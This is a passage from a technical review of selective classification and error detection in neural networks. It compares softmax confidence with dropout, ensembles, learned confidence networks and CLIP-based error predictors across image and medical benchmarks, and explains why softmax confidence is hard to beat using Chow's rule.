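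| Dataset | AURC × 1,000, MSP / dropout average | Accuracy (%), single pass / dropout | Failure AUROC (%), MSP / dropout average |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 86.1 / 113 | 72.8 / 68.0 | 86.5 / 84.5 |
| BREEDS | 1.89 / 1.54 | 97.9 / 97.6 | 94.3 / 95.6 |
| CAMELYON | 0.09 / 0.05 | 99.6 / 99.6 | 98.1 / 98.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.2 / 13.7 | 91.6 / 90.9 | 90.3 / 91.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 / 0.86 | 98.8 / 98.5 | 94.9 / 96.0 |
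| SVHN | 4.02 / 3.70 | 97.7 / 97.7 | 90.2 / 90.8 |

The exception is iWildCam, where the dropout version is almost five points less accurate and also ranks its errors less well. Jaeger and colleagues tuned the transformer's learning rate and use of dropout separately for each type of score, and the chosen settings differ on iWildCam, so both results may come from the training rather than the sampling.

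Which method does better on CIFAR-100 depends on the metric. The dropout average has the better AURC, but it makes more classification errors and has a worse AUGRC, at 0.0114 against 0.0110 for the MSP. These AUGRC values are calculated from the accuracy and failure AUROC in the table.

The transformer also exposed a rounding problem in the MSP. Computers normally store these probabilities as 32-bit numbers, and the largest 32-bit number below 1 is about 0.99999994. Once the winning logit exceeds the others by about 17, the softmax value rounds to exactly 1. Predictions with leads of 18 and 30 then have the same confidence, although ranking them by lead would separate them. With 64-bit numbers, this doesn't happen until the lead is about 37.

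Jaeger and colleagues measured the damage by computing the same scores at different precisions.

| Vision transformer on | Predictions affected by rounding at 32 bits | Failure AUROC at 32 bits | Failure AUROC at 64 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.8% | 85.9% | 94.9% |
| BREEDS | 52.6% | 88.9% | 94.4% |
| SVHN | 47.2% | 83.6% | 88.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 30.3% | 90.1% | 90.3% |
| iWildCam | 14.9% | 80.4% | 80.4% |
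| CAMELYON | 14.5% | 96.4% | 96.4% |

On CIFAR-10, the default precision lowers the MSP's failure AUROC by nine points, more than six times the largest gain from dropout in either earlier table. Rounding does little harm when almost all the tied predictions are correct, which is presumably why the drop on CIFAR-100 is so small. The convolutional networks are less confident, and none lost more than 0.1 points.

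FD-Shifts uses 64-bit values, so its comparisons avoid this rounding problem. Any other study that computed the MSP at 32 bits from a very confident network may have made the baseline look worse than it is. Converting the logits to 64 bits before softmax, or dividing them by a constant to shrink the gaps between them, fixes this with little extra computation.

### Nine scores on medical images

Bernhardt and colleagues compared nine scores on six medical datasets: the MSP, Monte Carlo dropout, last-layer Laplace, SWAG, ensembles of three networks, ConfidNet, DOCTOR, TrustScore and DUQ. DOCTOR is computed from the sum of the squared class probabilities, while TrustScore and DUQ are based on distances in the network's internal features. They trained each network from five random seeds, with dropout throughout.

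None of the scores consistently beat the MSP across the datasets, either on failure AUROC or on the share of errors accepted when the system accepts 80% of correct predictions. Bernhardt and colleagues got the same result when they repeated the test with two other network designs, leaving out SWAG, ConfidNet and DUQ to save computation. The MSP was a strong baseline but not a good safeguard, because the system accepted a very high share of the errors on most datasets, even though failure AUROC was above 75% on all of them.

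The ensembles did improve classification. The table gives accuracy for the first four datasets and, for the last two, the AUROC for separating diseased from healthy cases.

| Dataset | Single network | Dropout average | SWAG | Ensemble of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OrganAMNIST (abdominal CT, 11 organs) | 90.2% | 90.2% | 91.0% | 92.1% |
| PathMNIST (colon tissue, 9 classes) | 83.8% | 83.2% | 83.0% | 85.3% |
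| TissueMNIST (kidney cells, 8 classes) | 66.3% | 66.4% | 67.0% | 68.2% |
| BUSI (breast ultrasound, 3 classes) | 74.0% | 74.0% | 79.2% | 74.2% |
| RSNA (chest X-rays, pneumonia) | 87.1% | 87.3% | 87.3% | 87.7% |
| EyePACS (retina photographs) | 89.9% | 89.9% | 91.3% | 91.8% |

The ensembles beat the single network on all six, by 0.2 to 1.9 points. A hospital that used the ensemble would get fewer wrong diagnoses, but it shouldn't expect the ensemble to flag the remaining ones any better.

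A finding of "not consistently better" doesn't rule out a small average gain, and gains of the size seen in FD-Shifts would be hard to detect with five seeds. The dropout was also mild, with each unit having a 10% chance of being switched off. Bernhardt and colleagues averaged ten passes, though they saw no notable improvement from using more. Their ensembles were small, and the five they tested were different selections from the same five networks, so the spread between them understates how much independently trained ensembles would vary.

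Some of the datasets are also weak tests. BUSI has 780 images, and a fifth of them were used for testing, so a model with 74% accuracy makes about 40 errors. With so few errors, a failure AUROC near 80% has a standard error of roughly four percentage points.

The two disease-detection results are hard to compare with results from classifiers that simply pick the likelier class. Bernhardt and colleagues set the classification threshold so that 20% of healthy validation cases were labelled diseased, and used the probability of the predicted class as the confidence. If the threshold were 0.3, a scan with a disease probability of 0.31 would be labelled diseased with a confidence of 0.31, while one at 0.29 would be labelled healthy with a confidence of 0.71. The averaged softmax scores also jump at the threshold, so this doesn't obviously favour the baseline.

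### Retina photographs on which dropout and ensembles won

Band, Rudner and colleagues (2022) used one of the same datasets in *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* and got a result much more favourable to dropout and ensembles. Diabetic retinopathy is retinal damage that can lead to blindness. The researchers trained classifiers on 35,126 EyePACS photographs to detect cases serious enough to need an eye specialist, and tested them on another 42,670. They then withheld the most uncertain cases, as if sending them to an expert, and measured accuracy on the rest. They trained each method from six seeds, used five samples per model and built ensembles of three models.

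The last column below, derived from the other figures, shows the share of each method's errors that remain among the accepted cases when half of all cases go to the expert.

| Method | Accuracy, none referred | Accuracy, 50% referred | Accuracy, 70% referred | Errors still accepted at 50% referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 88.6% | 95.9% | 96.5% | 18% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.9% | 97.4% | 98.1% | 14% |
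| Deep ensemble | 90.3% | 97.2% | 97.9% | 14% |
| Ensemble of dropout networks | 91.6% | 97.8% | 98.4% | 13% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 85.7% | 94.5% | 95.9% | 19% |

The baseline here is equivalent to the MSP because Band and colleagues ranked cases by predictive entropy, which gives the same order as the top probability when there are only two classes.

Dropout and the ensemble also rank errors better at 50% referral, so their advantage doesn't come only from higher accuracy. The first three methods in the table all accept about 54% of their correct predictions at that threshold, but dropout and the ensemble accept a smaller share of their errors. The size of the gap is uncertain because the single network's results were less stable, with an accuracy of 95.9 ± 0.4% at 50% referral.

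Band and colleagues' comparison with dropout has the flaw that Bernhardt and colleagues pointed out, because the single network was trained without dropout. That network had a disease AUROC of 87.4%, compared with 91.4% for Monte Carlo dropout. In Bernhardt and colleagues' EyePACS results, a network trained with dropout had an AUROC of 89.9% whether they used one ordinary pass or averaged ten random ones. Training with dropout could therefore explain a good part of the gain that Band and colleagues found, although the two groups tuned their networks differently and the figures are not strictly comparable.

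That objection doesn't apply to the deep ensemble, whose members are the same kind of network as the baseline, so its results are the best evidence here that ensembles can improve error ranking on ordinary data. But the results are mixed even within this one benchmark. After half the cases are referred to the expert, the ensemble's disease AUROC on the rest is 91.7%, hardly better than the single network's 91.1 ± 1.8%, while dropout reaches 95.3%.

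Whether a method is called Bayesian tells us very little about how well it did in these results. Mean-field variational inference, which learns a separate Gaussian for each weight, is a more explicit attempt at Bayesian inference than a deep ensemble, but it did worse than the single network at every referral rate in the table.

### Do ensembles offer more than a better classifier?

Much of the reputation of ensembles comes from metrics other than error ranking. Like Jaeger and colleagues, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) objected to comparing different models by failure AUROC in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*. They used the log-likelihood instead, the average logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the true class. Before measuring it, they applied temperature scaling to every model, dividing all its logits by one constant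 fitted on held-out data. They found that without this step, the order of the methods could change with the temperature.

Ashukha and colleagues then expressed each method's result as the size of the deep ensemble that would match it. For example, if averaging 50 dropout passes gives the same log-likelihood as a deep ensemble of two networks, its "deep ensemble equivalent" is two. Across CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, most of the popular methods needed dozens of samples to match an ensemble of a few networks. Deep ensembles were best for any given number of passes at test time. Dropout, Laplace and variational inference were in the weakest group, and the researchers suggested that this is because these methods sample only around one solution, while separately trained networks reach different ones.

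This is good evidence that ensembles give better probabilities, but it is little evidence that they rank errors better. The temperature-scaled log-likelihood had a correlation of more than 0.95 with accuracy, so a method can score well on it mainly by being right more often. Temperature scaling also removed much of the apparent Bayesian advantage. After scaling, ordinary networks matched dropout, Laplace and variational inference in most cases on three of the network designs.

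A single unmodified network can also average its outputs over several randomly cropped or mirrored copies of an image, which takes less compute than training an ensemble. On ImageNet, this came surprisingly close to a plain deep ensemble that used the same number of passes. Dropout, Laplace and variational inference also improved when Ashukha and colleagues added random crops, but only to about the level of the single network with the same crops.

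Ensemble size might explain some of the disagreement between benchmarks. According to *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024), the original experiments by Lakshminarayanan and colleagues showed a significant improvement with five networks and little further improvement beyond ten. The medical benchmarks used only three networks, but that was enough to raise accuracy on all six of Bernhardt and colleagues' datasets, so size alone doesn't explain why ranking didn't improve too.

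If the main benefit is accuracy, a larger or better-trained single network might provide it too. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) argues, chiefly about unfamiliar and shifted data, that a single larger network can reproduce the benefits that people credit to ensembles. This implies that a five-network ensemble should be compared with the MSP of the best single network that uses the same amount of computation, which is a stricter baseline than most comparisons use. Neither medical benchmark included that comparison.

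### Recent gains without a softmax baseline

Newer papers still report progress in detecting errors, but the two most relevant comparisons from 2026 don't include the MSP in the tests that matter for this question.

Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Courtroom Analogy*, propose an evidential method called MoDEX. Evidential networks predict a distribution over possible class probabilities in a single pass, without dropout samples or extra networks. For error detection, Yoon and Kim report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), treating correct predictions as the positive class. With this choice, a random ranking has an AUPR equal to the classifier's accuracy, so AUPR rises with accuracy as well as with better ranking. These are some of their CIFAR-100 results; I-EDL, DAEDL and F-EDL are earlier evidential methods.

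| Method | Accuracy | AUPR for error detection |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 65.9% | 92.0% |
| I-EDL | 66.4% | 92.8% |
| DAEDL | 66.0% | 86.0% |
| F-EDL | 69.4% | 94.0% |
| MoDEX | 75.9% | 96.2% |

MoDEX leads dropout by 4.2 points of AUPR, but it is also ten points more accurate, and a rough calculation suggests that accuracy alone could explain more than half of the lead. The calculation assumes that the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow two normal distributions of equal variance, with a failure AUROC of 87.4%, the value for the MSP on CIFAR-100 in FD-Shifts. At the same AUROC, raising accuracy from 65.9% to 75.9% lifts the AUPR from about 93% to about 95%.

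The comparison is cleaner among methods with nearly equal accuracy. Of these, I-EDL is 0.8 points above dropout and DAEDL is 6 points below it, so the results show no general advantage for evidential methods. Yoon and Kim took the competing methods' results from earlier papers instead of retraining the networks, so differences in training may contribute to the gaps. They left the MSP out of this comparison, though they included it in a test of detecting corrupted images.

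Although MoDEX is built to represent a distribution over class probabilities, its score for finding errors is the entropy of the average probabilities, which is closely related to the MSP. It uses the spread of the distribution to detect unfamiliar inputs.

*Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* (Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues, 2026) compared deep ensembles with dropout, SWAG, Laplace and other Bayesian methods on image datasets. Deep ensembles were strongest overall, though they required too much computation to include on ImageNet. The methods were scored by the variance of their sampled probabilities and by mutual information. Both scores measure disagreement between predictions, which a single ordinary network can't provide, so the comparison didn't include the MSP. The result shows that disagreement is more useful when it comes from ensembles than from dropout,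 but leaves untested whether ranking by ensemble disagreement finds more errors than ranking by the MSP. In FD-Shifts, a similar score often found fewer errors than the MSP.

They found no practical difference between a Bayesian treatment of only the last layer and one of the whole network. On a film-review task with the small language model GPT-2, the last-layer version had a failure AUROC of 82.3 ± 2.5%, while the full version had 84.2 ± 1.5% and took about ten times as long to run. This weakens the possible objection that Bernhardt and colleagues' Laplace score failed to beat the MSP only because they applied it to the last layer.

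## Do networks trained to predict their own errors do better?

Learned confidence scores come from networks trained to predict whether a classifier is right. They beat the maximum softmax probability (MSP) on some datasets, once by a wide margin, but none does so reliably. Some of the apparent gain comes from a better classifier rather than the learned score.

### How the learned scores work

In *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019), Corbière, Thome and colleagues object that the MSP is high by construction, even for errors, because it is the largest class probability. They prefer $p_y$, the probability the network gives the true class. If $p_y$ is above 1/2, the prediction must be right, because no other class can have a higher probability. If $p_y$ is below $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, some other class must have a higher probability, so the prediction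 is wrong. Between these values either is possible, but on CIFAR-10 the $p_y$ values of right and wrong predictions hardly overlapped.

That separation is less impressive than it looks, because computing $p_y$ requires the true label, which nobody has at test time. ConfidNet is a network that estimates $p_y$ from the image:

1. Train a classifier in the ordinary way and freeze it.
2. Attach five new layers to its penultimate layer, ending in a single output $\hat c(x)$ between 0 and 1.
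3. Train the new layers on the classifier's own training images to minimise the average of $(\hat c(x) - p_y(x))^2$.
4. Copy the classifier's feature layers and fine-tune the copy for the confidence output. The original still does the classifying, so its predictions don't change.

The squared error is smallest when the output equals the average of $p_y$ over the labels that an input like $x$ could have:

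$$c^*(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} P(k \mid x)\, p_k(x)$$

If the softmax probabilities are accurate, $P(k \mid x) = p_k(x)$ and the target is $\sum_k p_k^2$. Computing this sum requires only the softmax output, not a second network, and with two classes it ranks inputs exactly as the MSP does. ConfidNet can therefore add much only where the softmax probabilities are wrong and the network's features contain signs that they are wrong.

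Two other methods build an option to abstain into the classifier, and Pugnana, Perini and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification*, set out both. Deep Gamblers adds one extra output to the softmax, $p_0$, which represents keeping one's money instead of betting on a class. The loss for an example is

$$-\log\left(p_y + \frac{p_0}{o}\right)$$

where $o$ is a payoff chosen in advance. A larger $o$ makes abstaining less attractive. With $o = 2.2$, the best output abstains completely if no class has more than a 45% chance of being right. If one class has an 80% chance and the rest is spread thinly over many others, the best $p_0$ is 0.37, and at 95% it falls to 0.09. In such cases the ideal abstention output gives the same ranking as an accurate MSP.

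SelectiveNet has one output that classifies and another, $k(x)$, that decides how far to accept the example. Its main loss is

$$\frac{\text{average of } \ell(x)\,k(x)}{\bar k} + \lambda \max(0,\, c - \bar k)^2$$

where $\ell$ is the classification loss, $\bar k$ the average acceptance and $c$ the coverage that the user wants. The first term is the loss on accepted examples, and the second stops the network from accepting almost nothing. A further output classifies every example during training, so that the shared layers don't overfit to the accepted ones. Each target coverage needs its own network.

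DeVries and Taylor designed their confidence output in 2018 to detect unfamiliar inputs. The network produces a number $c$ alongside its class probabilities $p$, and training replaces $p$ with $c\,p + (1-c)\,y$, where $y$ is the correct answer. A lower $c$ therefore reduces the classification loss, but it increases a penalty proportional to $-\log c$. The total loss is lowest when the network lowers $c$ only on examples it would otherwise get badly wrong.

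Correctness ranking loss, which Moon and colleagues proposed in 2020, adds no output to the network. It records how often the network has classified each training example correctly so far. For a pair of examples, it adds a penalty unless the one with the better record has the higher confidence by at least the difference between their records. Only the training changes, and the confidence can still be the MSP.

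### Too few mistakes to learn from

A modern classifier gets nearly all of its training images right, and whenever it is right, $p_y$ and the MSP are equal. Without any training errors, ConfidNet would learn to copy the MSP. Correctness ranking loss partly avoids this problem because it also counts errors from earlier in training, including those on examples that the network now gets right.

Because the classifier makes more mistakes on held-out images, Corbière and colleagues tried training the error predictor on a held-out 10% of the data. AUPR-Error, the area under the precision-recall curve with errors as the positive class, fell from 57.3% to 33.4% with the simplest network on MNIST and from 49.9% to 48.9% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it rose slightly, from 73.7% to 73.9%.

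The number of available errors probably explains the difference. The CIFAR-100 classifier was right on 95.6% of its training images but only 66.0% of the held-out ones. That is roughly 2,000 errors among 45,000 training images and 1,700 among 5,000 held-out images, so switching to the held-out set left almost as many errors to learn from. On MNIST, accuracy was above 97% on both sets, so the held-out set, a ninth the size of the training set, contained far fewer errors. Holding out more images would help the error predictor but hurt the classifier.

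Training ConfidNet on right-or-wrong labels instead of $p_y$ lowered AUPR-Error by 2.0 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.6 points on CamVid, a set of street scenes in which the network labels every pixel. Corbière and colleagues suggest that $p_y$ gives finer information about each prediction, which matters most when errors are scarce.

### The original claim for ConfidNet

Corbière and colleagues reported that ConfidNet beat its rivals "in every setting". Their dropout score was the entropy of the averaged prediction.

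| Dataset and network | Failure AUROC (%), MSP / dropout / ConfidNet | AUPR-Error (%), MSP / dropout / ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer | 97.13 / 97.15 / 97.83 | 37.7 / 38.2 / 57.4 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 98.63 / 98.65 / 98.82 | 35.1 / 38.5 / 45.9 |
| SVHN | 93.20 / 92.85 / 93.44 | 48.2 / 43.9 / 50.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.53 / 92.08 / 92.12 | 45.4 / 46.4 / 49.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 85.67 / 86.09 / 86.28 | 72.0 / 72.6 / 73.7 |
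| CamVid | 84.42 / 84.58 / 85.02 | 48.5 / 49.4 / 50.5 |

ConfidNet has the highest failure AUROC in every row, but it beats the MSP by only 0.2 to 0.7 points and dropout on CIFAR-10 by 0.04. The table doesn't report the spread over repeated training runs, so leads that small could be chance. The ranking also depends on the metric. When correct predictions are the positive class, dropout has a higher area under the precision-recall curve than ConfidNet on CIFAR-10 (99.27% against 99.24%) and CIFAR-100 (92.96% against 92.68%).

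### The same scores on six datasets

Jaeger and colleagues included three learned scores in FD-Shifts, all with convolutional networks. The table shows AURC × 1,000 on ordinary test data. The second column gives the MSP result for what appears to be the same classifier that ConfidNet used, since the accuracies match.

| Dataset | MSP | MSP, ConfidNet's classifier | ConfidNet | Deep Gamblers, abstention output | DeVries and Taylor | Dropout average |
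|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 62.3 | 69.0 | 143 | 101 | 95.8 | 52.6 |
| BREEDS | 8.19 | 8.19 | 8.30 | 11.0 | 9.71 | 7.79 |
| CAMELYON | 10.1 | 10.1 | 5.04 | 4.08 | 33.8 | 6.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.2 | 77.4 | 72.7 | 89.8 | 91.3 | 67.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.62 | 5.62 | 5.32 | 5.39 | 5.22 | 5.23 |
| SVHN | 4.85 | 4.85 | 4.81 | 5.68 | 7.27 | 4.75 |

ConfidNet beats the selected MSP baseline on three of the six datasets, Deep Gamblers beats it on two, and DeVries and Taylor's confidence output beats it only on CIFAR-10. When the classifier is held fixed, ConfidNet beats MSP on four of the six.

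ConfidNet's two extreme results both come from how well its confidence scores ranked correct predictions above errors, since its classifier was about as accurate as the baseline each time. On iWildCam, its accuracy was 76.0% against the baseline's 76.2%, but its failure AUROC was 70.8% against 89.1%. On CAMELYON, both classifiers were 94.0% accurate, and ConfidNet raised failure AUROC from 89.2% to 95.6%. No other score in FD-Shifts improved on the MSP's ranking by as much on ordinary test data. So the softmax output can miss information about errors, although the CAMELYON results varied a lot between runs.

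It is hard to predict whether ConfidNet will outperform the MSP on a new dataset. ConfidNet trained for only eight epochs (passes through the training data) on iWildCam, compared with 220 on CIFAR, so it may have needed more training. But four epochs were enough on CAMELYON. An engineer considering ConfidNet should first compare it with the MSP on labelled validation images, where a failure as large as the one on iWildCam would be easy to see.

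Poor reimplementation could also explain weak results, and Jaeger and colleagues checked for it. Their version of Deep Gamblers had a lower error rate on CIFAR-10 than the original at every coverage they compared, for example 0.54% against 0.66% at 80% coverage. They had no original results to compare against on iWildCam, which is newer than all three methods.

Other researchers' tests have not reproduced ConfidNet's early lead. Bernhardt and colleagues included it among the nine scores in their medical benchmark, and none of the nine consistently beat the MSP.

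### Why ConfidNet and dropout swap places on CIFAR

FD-Shifts reproduced ConfidNet's advantage over dropout in failure AUROC on both CIFAR datasets, but the dropout average had the better AURC on both. On CIFAR-10, ConfidNet's failure AUROC is slightly higher (94.2% against 94.1%), but its classifier is slightly less accurate (94.3% against 94.5%). The reason for the dropout average's better AURC is clearer on CIFAR-100 when AUGRC is split into one part for imperfect ranking and another for the number of errors.

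| CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | AUGRC from imperfect ranking | AUGRC from number of errors | Total AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConfidNet | 73.3% | 88.9% | 0.022 | 0.036 | 0.057 |
| Dropout average | 75.5% | 87.5% | 0.023 | 0.030 | 0.053 |

ConfidNet is slightly better at identifying the classifier's wrong answers, without changing any answers. Averaging predictions over dropout passes changes some answers, and here it produces about 200 fewer errors among 9,000 test images. The benefit from this reduction in errors is about four times the benefit from ConfidNet's better ranking.

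The dropout average is therefore the better choice on CIFAR-100 for someone who can choose the whole system. Someone who has to keep an existing classifier and can run only one pass per image may still gain from ConfidNet, which cut AURC from 77.4 to 72.7 on the same network. However, retraining without dropout and using the plain MSP gave a lower AURC of 70.2.

### Discarding the abstention output

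Deep Gamblers and SelectiveNet change how the classifier learns, so their results could reflect better classification, better selection or both. To separate these effects, Feng and colleagues trained networks with each method in *Towards Better Selective Classification* (2022), then ranked the predictions by softmax confidence instead of the output the method adds for selection. They also tested Self-Adaptive Training, which has an abstention output like Deep Gamblers and gradually mixes the network's own predictions into the training labels.

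On ImageNet100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, selecting by softmax worked better than using each method's own selector. Feng and colleagues concluded that these methods succeeded by "training a more generalizable classifier". On CIFAR-10, however, the abstention output of Deep Gamblers was slightly better than softmax at most coverages.

FD-Shifts reports similar results. Jaeger and colleagues also trained networks with the Deep Gamblers loss and ranked predictions by their softmax confidence, averaged over dropout passes. The softmax confidence had a lower AURC than the abstention output on five of the six datasets, including 54.8 against 101 on iWildCam and 66.3 against 89.8 on CIFAR-100. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the output, because the softmax version also benefited from 50 passes and its own choice of payoff.

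Comparing that score with the dropout average from an ordinary network is a fairer test of the training. Deep Gamblers training did better on four datasets, with AURCs of 4.30 against 6.93 on CAMELYON and 7.05 against 7.79 on BREEDS, but slightly worse on iWildCam and CIFAR-10. The loss seems worth trying for training classifiers, regardless of how useful its abstention output is.

*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023) cites the result of Feng and colleagues as a reason to treat the MSP as a strong baseline. That result also means that a new selector should beat the MSP of the network it comes with, not only the MSP of an ordinarily trained network.

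### Eighteen methods on 44 datasets

Pugnana and colleagues ran a much wider comparison, on 20 image datasets and 24 tabular datasets. They tuned each method, set its threshold for seven target coverages from 70% to 99%, and measured the error rate on accepted cases. To make datasets comparable, they divided that error rate by the error rate from always guessing the most common class. The table shows the two methods with the lowest average error and some of the worst.

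| Method | Several classes, 99% / 70% coverage | Two classes, 99% / 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of ten, average MSP | 0.182 / 0.117 | 0.485 / 0.365 |
| Single network, MSP | 0.197 / 0.127 | 0.488 / 0.363 |
| SELE | 0.252 / 0.217 | not among the two worst |
| REG | 0.256 / 0.256 | 0.544 / 0.529 |
| Deep Gamblers | not among the two worst | 0.615 / 0.564 |

REG and SELE train the classifier on half of the training data and an error predictor on the other half. This gives the predictor plenty of errors to learn from but leaves the classifier with half as many training examples. With several classes, rejecting 30% of the cases with REG brought no improvement.

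In Pugnana and colleagues' benchmark, the ensemble that ranked cases by average MSP came first at every coverage, but at each one at least nine other methods were statistically indistinguishable from it. ConfidNet, SelectiveNet and Deep Gamblers were each significantly worse than the top methods at least once, whereas the plain MSP never was. The same ensemble did significantly worse at least once when it ranked cases by entropy instead.

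These tests are limited because the researchers trained each method only once per dataset and resampled only the test set. A different random start could change the order of methods with similar results, but the large gaps for REG and Deep Gamblers are less likely to disappear.

SelectiveNet also rejected the rare class too often on seven two-class datasets in which one class was rare. At 70% coverage, the rare class's share of the accepted cases was on average only 37.5% of its share of the whole dataset. Most of the other methods had the same problem. In a medical setting where disease is rare, this would send a disproportionate number of sick patients' scans to a doctor. The hospital may want that, but a low overall error rate wouldn't reveal it.

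### Vision-language models supply more errors

The shortage of training errors is less serious for models like CLIP, which classify an image by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a dog". CLIP can do this without training on the dataset, so it often misclassifies the dataset's training images. A softmax converts the similarities between the image and the texts into class probabilities, the largest of which is again the MSP.

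Lafon, Karmim and colleagues (2025) train an error predictor for CLIP in *ViLU*. Its inputs are representations of the image and the predicted text, and a mixture of all the candidate texts weighted by their relevance to the image. The mixture lets the predictor account for close alternatives, such as two similar breeds of dog. They report consistent gains over the MSP on 13 labelled image datasets and three collections of captioned images. Earlier methods struggled to beat the MSP, and learned scores that used only the image fell below it on the captioned collections.

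Lafon and colleagues found that training on right-or-wrong labels worked better than training to predict the model's loss, whereas such labels had made ConfidNet worse. A plausible reason is that Lafon and colleagues had more errors to train on. They acknowledge that the MSP remains strong where CLIP is accurate enough.

These gains need independent testing, especially because ViLU and ConfidNet share a co-author, Nicolas Thome, and ConfidNet's early lead did not hold across other datasets. ViLU also learns from labelled examples that CLIP's MSP doesn't use. A stricter comparison would fine-tune CLIP on the same labels and use its MSP as the baseline.

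*Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models* (2025) keeps the MSP as its score and changes only the training, adding artificial examples that reduce overconfidence. *FailSAE* (2026) instead trains a five-layer network on features extracted from CLIP to sort predictions into four groups: correct, wrong on a familiar kind of input, wrong on an unfamiliar kind, and wrong because of a deliberate attack. The MSP can't make these distinctions, which could matter to someone deciding whether to relabel data, retrain the model or investigate an attacker.

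## Why is softmax confidence hard to beat?

If a network's probabilities were true, ranking its predictions by maximum softmax probability (MSP) would give the best possible ordering, and dropout, ensembles and learned scores could not improve on it. This result, Chow's rule, is the main theoretical reason to expect MSP to do well. Trained networks don't output true probabilities, so the rule explains the benchmark results only if the errors in those probabilities mostly preserve the order of the predictions.

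### Chow's rule

Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied how a machine reading printed characters could make the fewest errors at a given rejection rate. Chow's rule is to reject the inputs with the highest probability of error. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that this rule is the best policy for any fixed classifier, even a poor one.

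Let $r(x)$ be the probability that the classifier's answer for input $x$ is wrong. If the softmax probabilities are the true ones, $r(x) = 1 - \max_k p_k(x)$, so accepting the inputs with the lowest $r$ is the same as accepting those with the highest MSP. Suppose the system has to accept a fraction $c$ of all inputs. Let $A^*$ be the set with the lowest $r$, so that $r \le \beta$ inside it and $r \ge \beta$ outside it for some cutoff $\beta$, and let $A$ be any other set of the same size. The inputs that are only in $A$ have the same total probability as those that are only in $A^*$, so

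$$\text{risk}(A) - \text{risk}(A^*) = \frac{1}{c}\left(\int_{A \setminus A^*} r\,dP - \int_{A^* \setminus A} r\,dP\right) \ge \frac{\beta}{c}\Big(P(A \setminus A^*) - P(A^* \setminus A)\Big) = 0.$$

At any coverage, accepting the inputs with the lowest true error probability gives the lowest expected error rate. Ranking by true error probability therefore gives the lowest expected AURC and AUGRC. For a fixed classifier, it also gives the highest expected failure AUROC, because AUGRC then depends only on failure AUROC.

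The proof uses only the order in which $r(x)$ ranks inputs. Franc and colleagues call any score that preserves this order a proper uncertainty score. Overconfidence is therefore harmless if it doesn't change the order.

However, the score has to rank individual inputs correctly, and good calibration does not guarantee that. Suppose a model is always right on half of the inputs with an MSP of 0.8 and right 60% of the time on the other half. Its average accuracy is 80%, so the MSP is calibrated at that level, but a score that separated the two halves would catch errors that the MSP can't.

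Ordinary training pushes the network towards giving higher confidence to predictions that are more likely to be correct. The usual loss is the average of $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class. For any input, the expected loss is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the true ones. However, training is not guaranteed to reach those probabilities when the training set is finite and the network is large enough to memorise it.

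### Why disagreement misranks errors

Chow's rule also explains why a purely epistemic score suits this task badly. Take two inputs and two dropout passes, with entropies in nats:

| | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| First pass | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.99, 0.01) |
| Second pass | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.7, 0.3) |
| Average | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.845, 0.155) |
| Chance of error, if the average is right | 50% | 15.5% |
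| Predictive entropy | 0.693 | 0.431 |
| Expected entropy | 0.693 | 0.333 |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.098 |

The passes agree completely on input A, so its mutual information is zero, even though the prediction has only a 50% chance of being correct. Input B has higher mutual information, but its prediction is much more likely to be correct. If a test set contains equal numbers of inputs like A and B and the system may accept half of them, it accepts the B inputs when it uses the MSP of the averaged prediction, with an error rate of 15.5%. When it uses mutual information, it accepts the A inputs, with an error rate of 50%. The failure AUROC is 0.70 for the MSP and 0.30 for mutual information, which is worse than guessing.

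All of this is compatible with Bayesian averaging. If the average over the posterior is right, the chance that the averaged prediction is wrong is one minus its maximum softmax probability (MSP), however much the individual passes differ. So under Bayesian reasoning, the MSP of the average is the score to use for a one-off decision to accept or reject. Using this score was also the best way to combine dropout passes from the convolutional networks in the benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues.

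A better measure of epistemic uncertainty wouldn't solve the problem, because any score that ignores ambiguity will miss the errors that ambiguity causes. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists theoretical defects of mutual information, such as not being highest under complete ignorance, and uses the variance of each class probability instead. In the example, that variance is 0 for A and 0.021 for B, so it still ranks them in the wrong order.

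### Do the scores separate the two kinds of uncertainty?

Mutual information does far better than 0.30 on real data, and on several of Jaeger and colleagues' datasets it is only slightly behind the MSP, probably because it doesn't isolate epistemic uncertainty in practice.

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) reimplemented 19 methods, trained each with five seeds, and tested them on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. For the 12 methods that produce a distribution over class probabilities, they computed expected entropy (aleatoric) and mutual information (epistemic) for every image. The two measures usually ranked the images similarly, with a rank correlation between 0.78 and 0.99 on ImageNet and at least 0.93 for 11 of the 12 methods on CIFAR-10.

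Some correlation is unavoidable because ImageNet has relatively few ambiguous training images, so networks also know less about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45. They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between an ordinary network's uncertainty and the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training classes.

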